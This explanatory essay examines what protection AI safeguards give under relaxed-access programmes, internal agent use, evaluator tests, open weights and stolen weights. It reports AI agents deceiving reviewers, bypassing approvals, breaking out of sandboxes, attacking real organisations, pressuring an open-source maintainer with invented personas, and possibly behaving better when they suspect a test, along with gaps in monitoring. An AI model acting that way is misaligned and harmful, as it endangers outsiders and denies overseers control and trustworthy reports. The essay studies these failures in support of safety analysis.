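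The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes only the biology safeguards. It lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research and development that Fable 5.1 would pass to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by late August. Verified organisations can use it for their own internal research.

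OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

The same weights can give noticeably different results once a company relaxes the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Weaker Opus models completed some of the tasks that Fable's safeguards flagged, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Approved users gain most in the subjects that the safeguards block. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in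 the company's searches for flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### The maker's own staff and agents

A company's staff can choose which safeguards to put around the models they use, and they may have a newer model than the public does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an estimate that AI makes Anthropic's own AI research about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and concerns an internal model separate from Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic trained a fix into Mythos 5.2, the internal model would not have it unless Anthropic trained it in there too.

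Much of the internal use is by agents, which can write code and change systems with little supervision. For these agents, the layer around the model is the company's approval steps, which the agent may get past. In June, Anthropic listed shortcomings of Mythos 5, including a case in which the model tried to claim that a person had written its code so that it could avoid a second review. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was better aligned on most measures but could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automatic checks on its actions.

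Unlike people who jailbreak a model, staff who use it without the fix aren't trying to make it misbehave. But an agent inside the company may have access to code, accounts and computers that a chatbot user never gets, so a fault that would produce one bad reply in a chat window could do much more damage.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator may ask for the safeguards to be off, because a classifier that blocks every attack would hide what the model can do. AISI ran its July 2026 test with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on, and the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of Sol's 35.

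Those percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

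AISI had chosen to remove the classifiers and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders online. It said such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. That training, stored in the agents' weights, was therefore almost the only fix left against such actions, and it wasn't enough to prevent them.

The test was partly to blame, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI also has mixed evidence on whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

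AISI is building finer controls on internet access into these tests and will no longer grant access by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and more checks that the intended solution works. These measures don't change the models, but they will replace some of the protection AISI removed when it switched off the classifiers.

### The companies' own incidents

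OpenAI and Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another.

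Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

If the production classifiers were running during these incidents, they failed. If they were switched off, the incidents are evidence about the models and the test environments, but provide almost no evidence about the public chatbots. AISI calls switching them off common practice in tests of frontier models, so they may well have been off in the companies' tests too, though this inference is weaker than AISI's direct statement about its own runs.

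Both companies responded by slowing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning the company uses to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A pause gives agents fewer chances to do damage but doesn't change their tendencies.

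There is better evidence that Anthropic also changed the models. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If that improvement is real, approved users, evaluators and staff who use Mythos 5.2 benefit from it even without a classifier.

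But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the models behaving better because they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can publish a safety classifier alongside them, but the model will answer messages whether or not anyone has installed the classifier. Meta released a classifier called Llama Guard in 2023 for use with models such as its own Llama series. In its 2024 documentation for Llama 3.1, Meta tells developers to deploy the model within a larger system that has additional guardrails, but it has no way to check that everyone who downloads the model does so.

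Suppose an open model gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests, and its separate classifier catches 95% of those answers. If 60% of requests go to services that run the classifier, the overall rate is

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.3%

This average understates the risk from people who want a dangerous answer. They can choose a service without the classifier or run the model themselves, and for them the rate is 10%. It could rise much further if they also retrain the model on harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did with two small chat models.

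Blocking an ability in a closed model also achieves less when open models have it. According to Anthropic's account in DIGIT, other models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaw that Fable 5 found when Amazon's researchers got past its cybersecurity classifier. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, generally publishes its models' weights. If anyone can download a model with the same ability, a stricter classifier on Fable 5 mostly inconveniences Fable 5's users.

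### Stolen weights

A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open one. The maker's classifiers, usage records and account bans would stay on its servers, and the maker couldn't recall or update the copy. The copied model would still refuse some requests, but the thief could train the refusals away. Running a very large model takes expensive computers, which most criminals can't afford but a government could.

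In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards. It also believes that the unsafeguarded model could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's security to test the first judgement, but a company has little to gain by exaggerating how easily someone could get past its defences.

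According to the card, there are limits to how much such a thief would gain. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Later results are mixed. Most participants in a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without it, according to passages thezvi quotes from its system card. But none of the resulting plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

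People can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. They collect a large number of the model's replies and train another model on them. Anthropic reports that distillers often do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and warns that others could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. The classifiers give some protection, because a distiller can't train a model on answers that Fable 5 never gave. The copy should therefore be weakest in the subjects that the classifiers cover.

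### Can restricted access keep the exposure small?

A defender of fixes around the model can reply that hardly anyone uses these routes. The public gets the version with safeguards, while a small, vetted and monitored group gets something closer to the bare model. Suppose, to take invented figures, that one user in 100,000 wants to do serious harm. A public chatbot with 100 million users would have 1,000 such people, and classifiers that stop 99% of them would let 10 through. An approved programme with 10,000 users would have an average of 0.1 such people, so fewer would get through even if nothing stopped them.

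The calculation fails if dangerous people seek out the approved programme. If 20 of them apply with false credentials and the checks reject 95%, one still gets in. The quality of the vetting then matters more than the size of the group.

Anthropic verifies identities and asks for evidence that it can look up independently, but it lets organisations attest to some of their own security controls. Someone could also take over an honest user's account. Anthropic has tried to limit this risk by requiring frequent API key changes in the lowest tier and stricter sign-in controls in the higher ones.

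A company that runs the model itself can also withdraw access, which nobody can do once the weights are published. One company did so in June 2026, cutting off customers' access to Mythos 5 after Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. DIGIT reports that a group of US organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June.

The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging. AISI stopped its test within an hour of discovering what the agents were doing, but the agents had already been active for three days, since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* places the case among recent tests that exposed gaps in how people monitor and contain agents.

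Some approved customers are also exempt from data retention, so Anthropic has fewer records to search afterwards. Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with a system that runs automatic checks on data the customer stores. By default, the customer will do any human review. This protects the privacy of hospitals and banks, but it relies on organisations to report their own staff.

Monitoring may still have caught some misuse. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic said in September it had found examples in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. Some people were sceptical of the claim, and the examples Anthropic found can't show how much misuse it missed.

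The group with access is also growing. In June, only a small set of partners could use Mythos 5. By November, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. More defenders can now use the model, which was the purpose of the programme, but each expansion weakens the argument that hardly anyone has access.

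For stolen weights, the defence depends entirely on preventing the theft. A 2% chance of theft each year would add up to nearly 10% over five years (1 − 0.98^5), and a single theft would be permanent. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training would protect against misuse of a stolen copy better than any classifier. But the scientists in Anthropic's life-sciences programme would lose that knowledge too, because their version of the model runs on the same weights.
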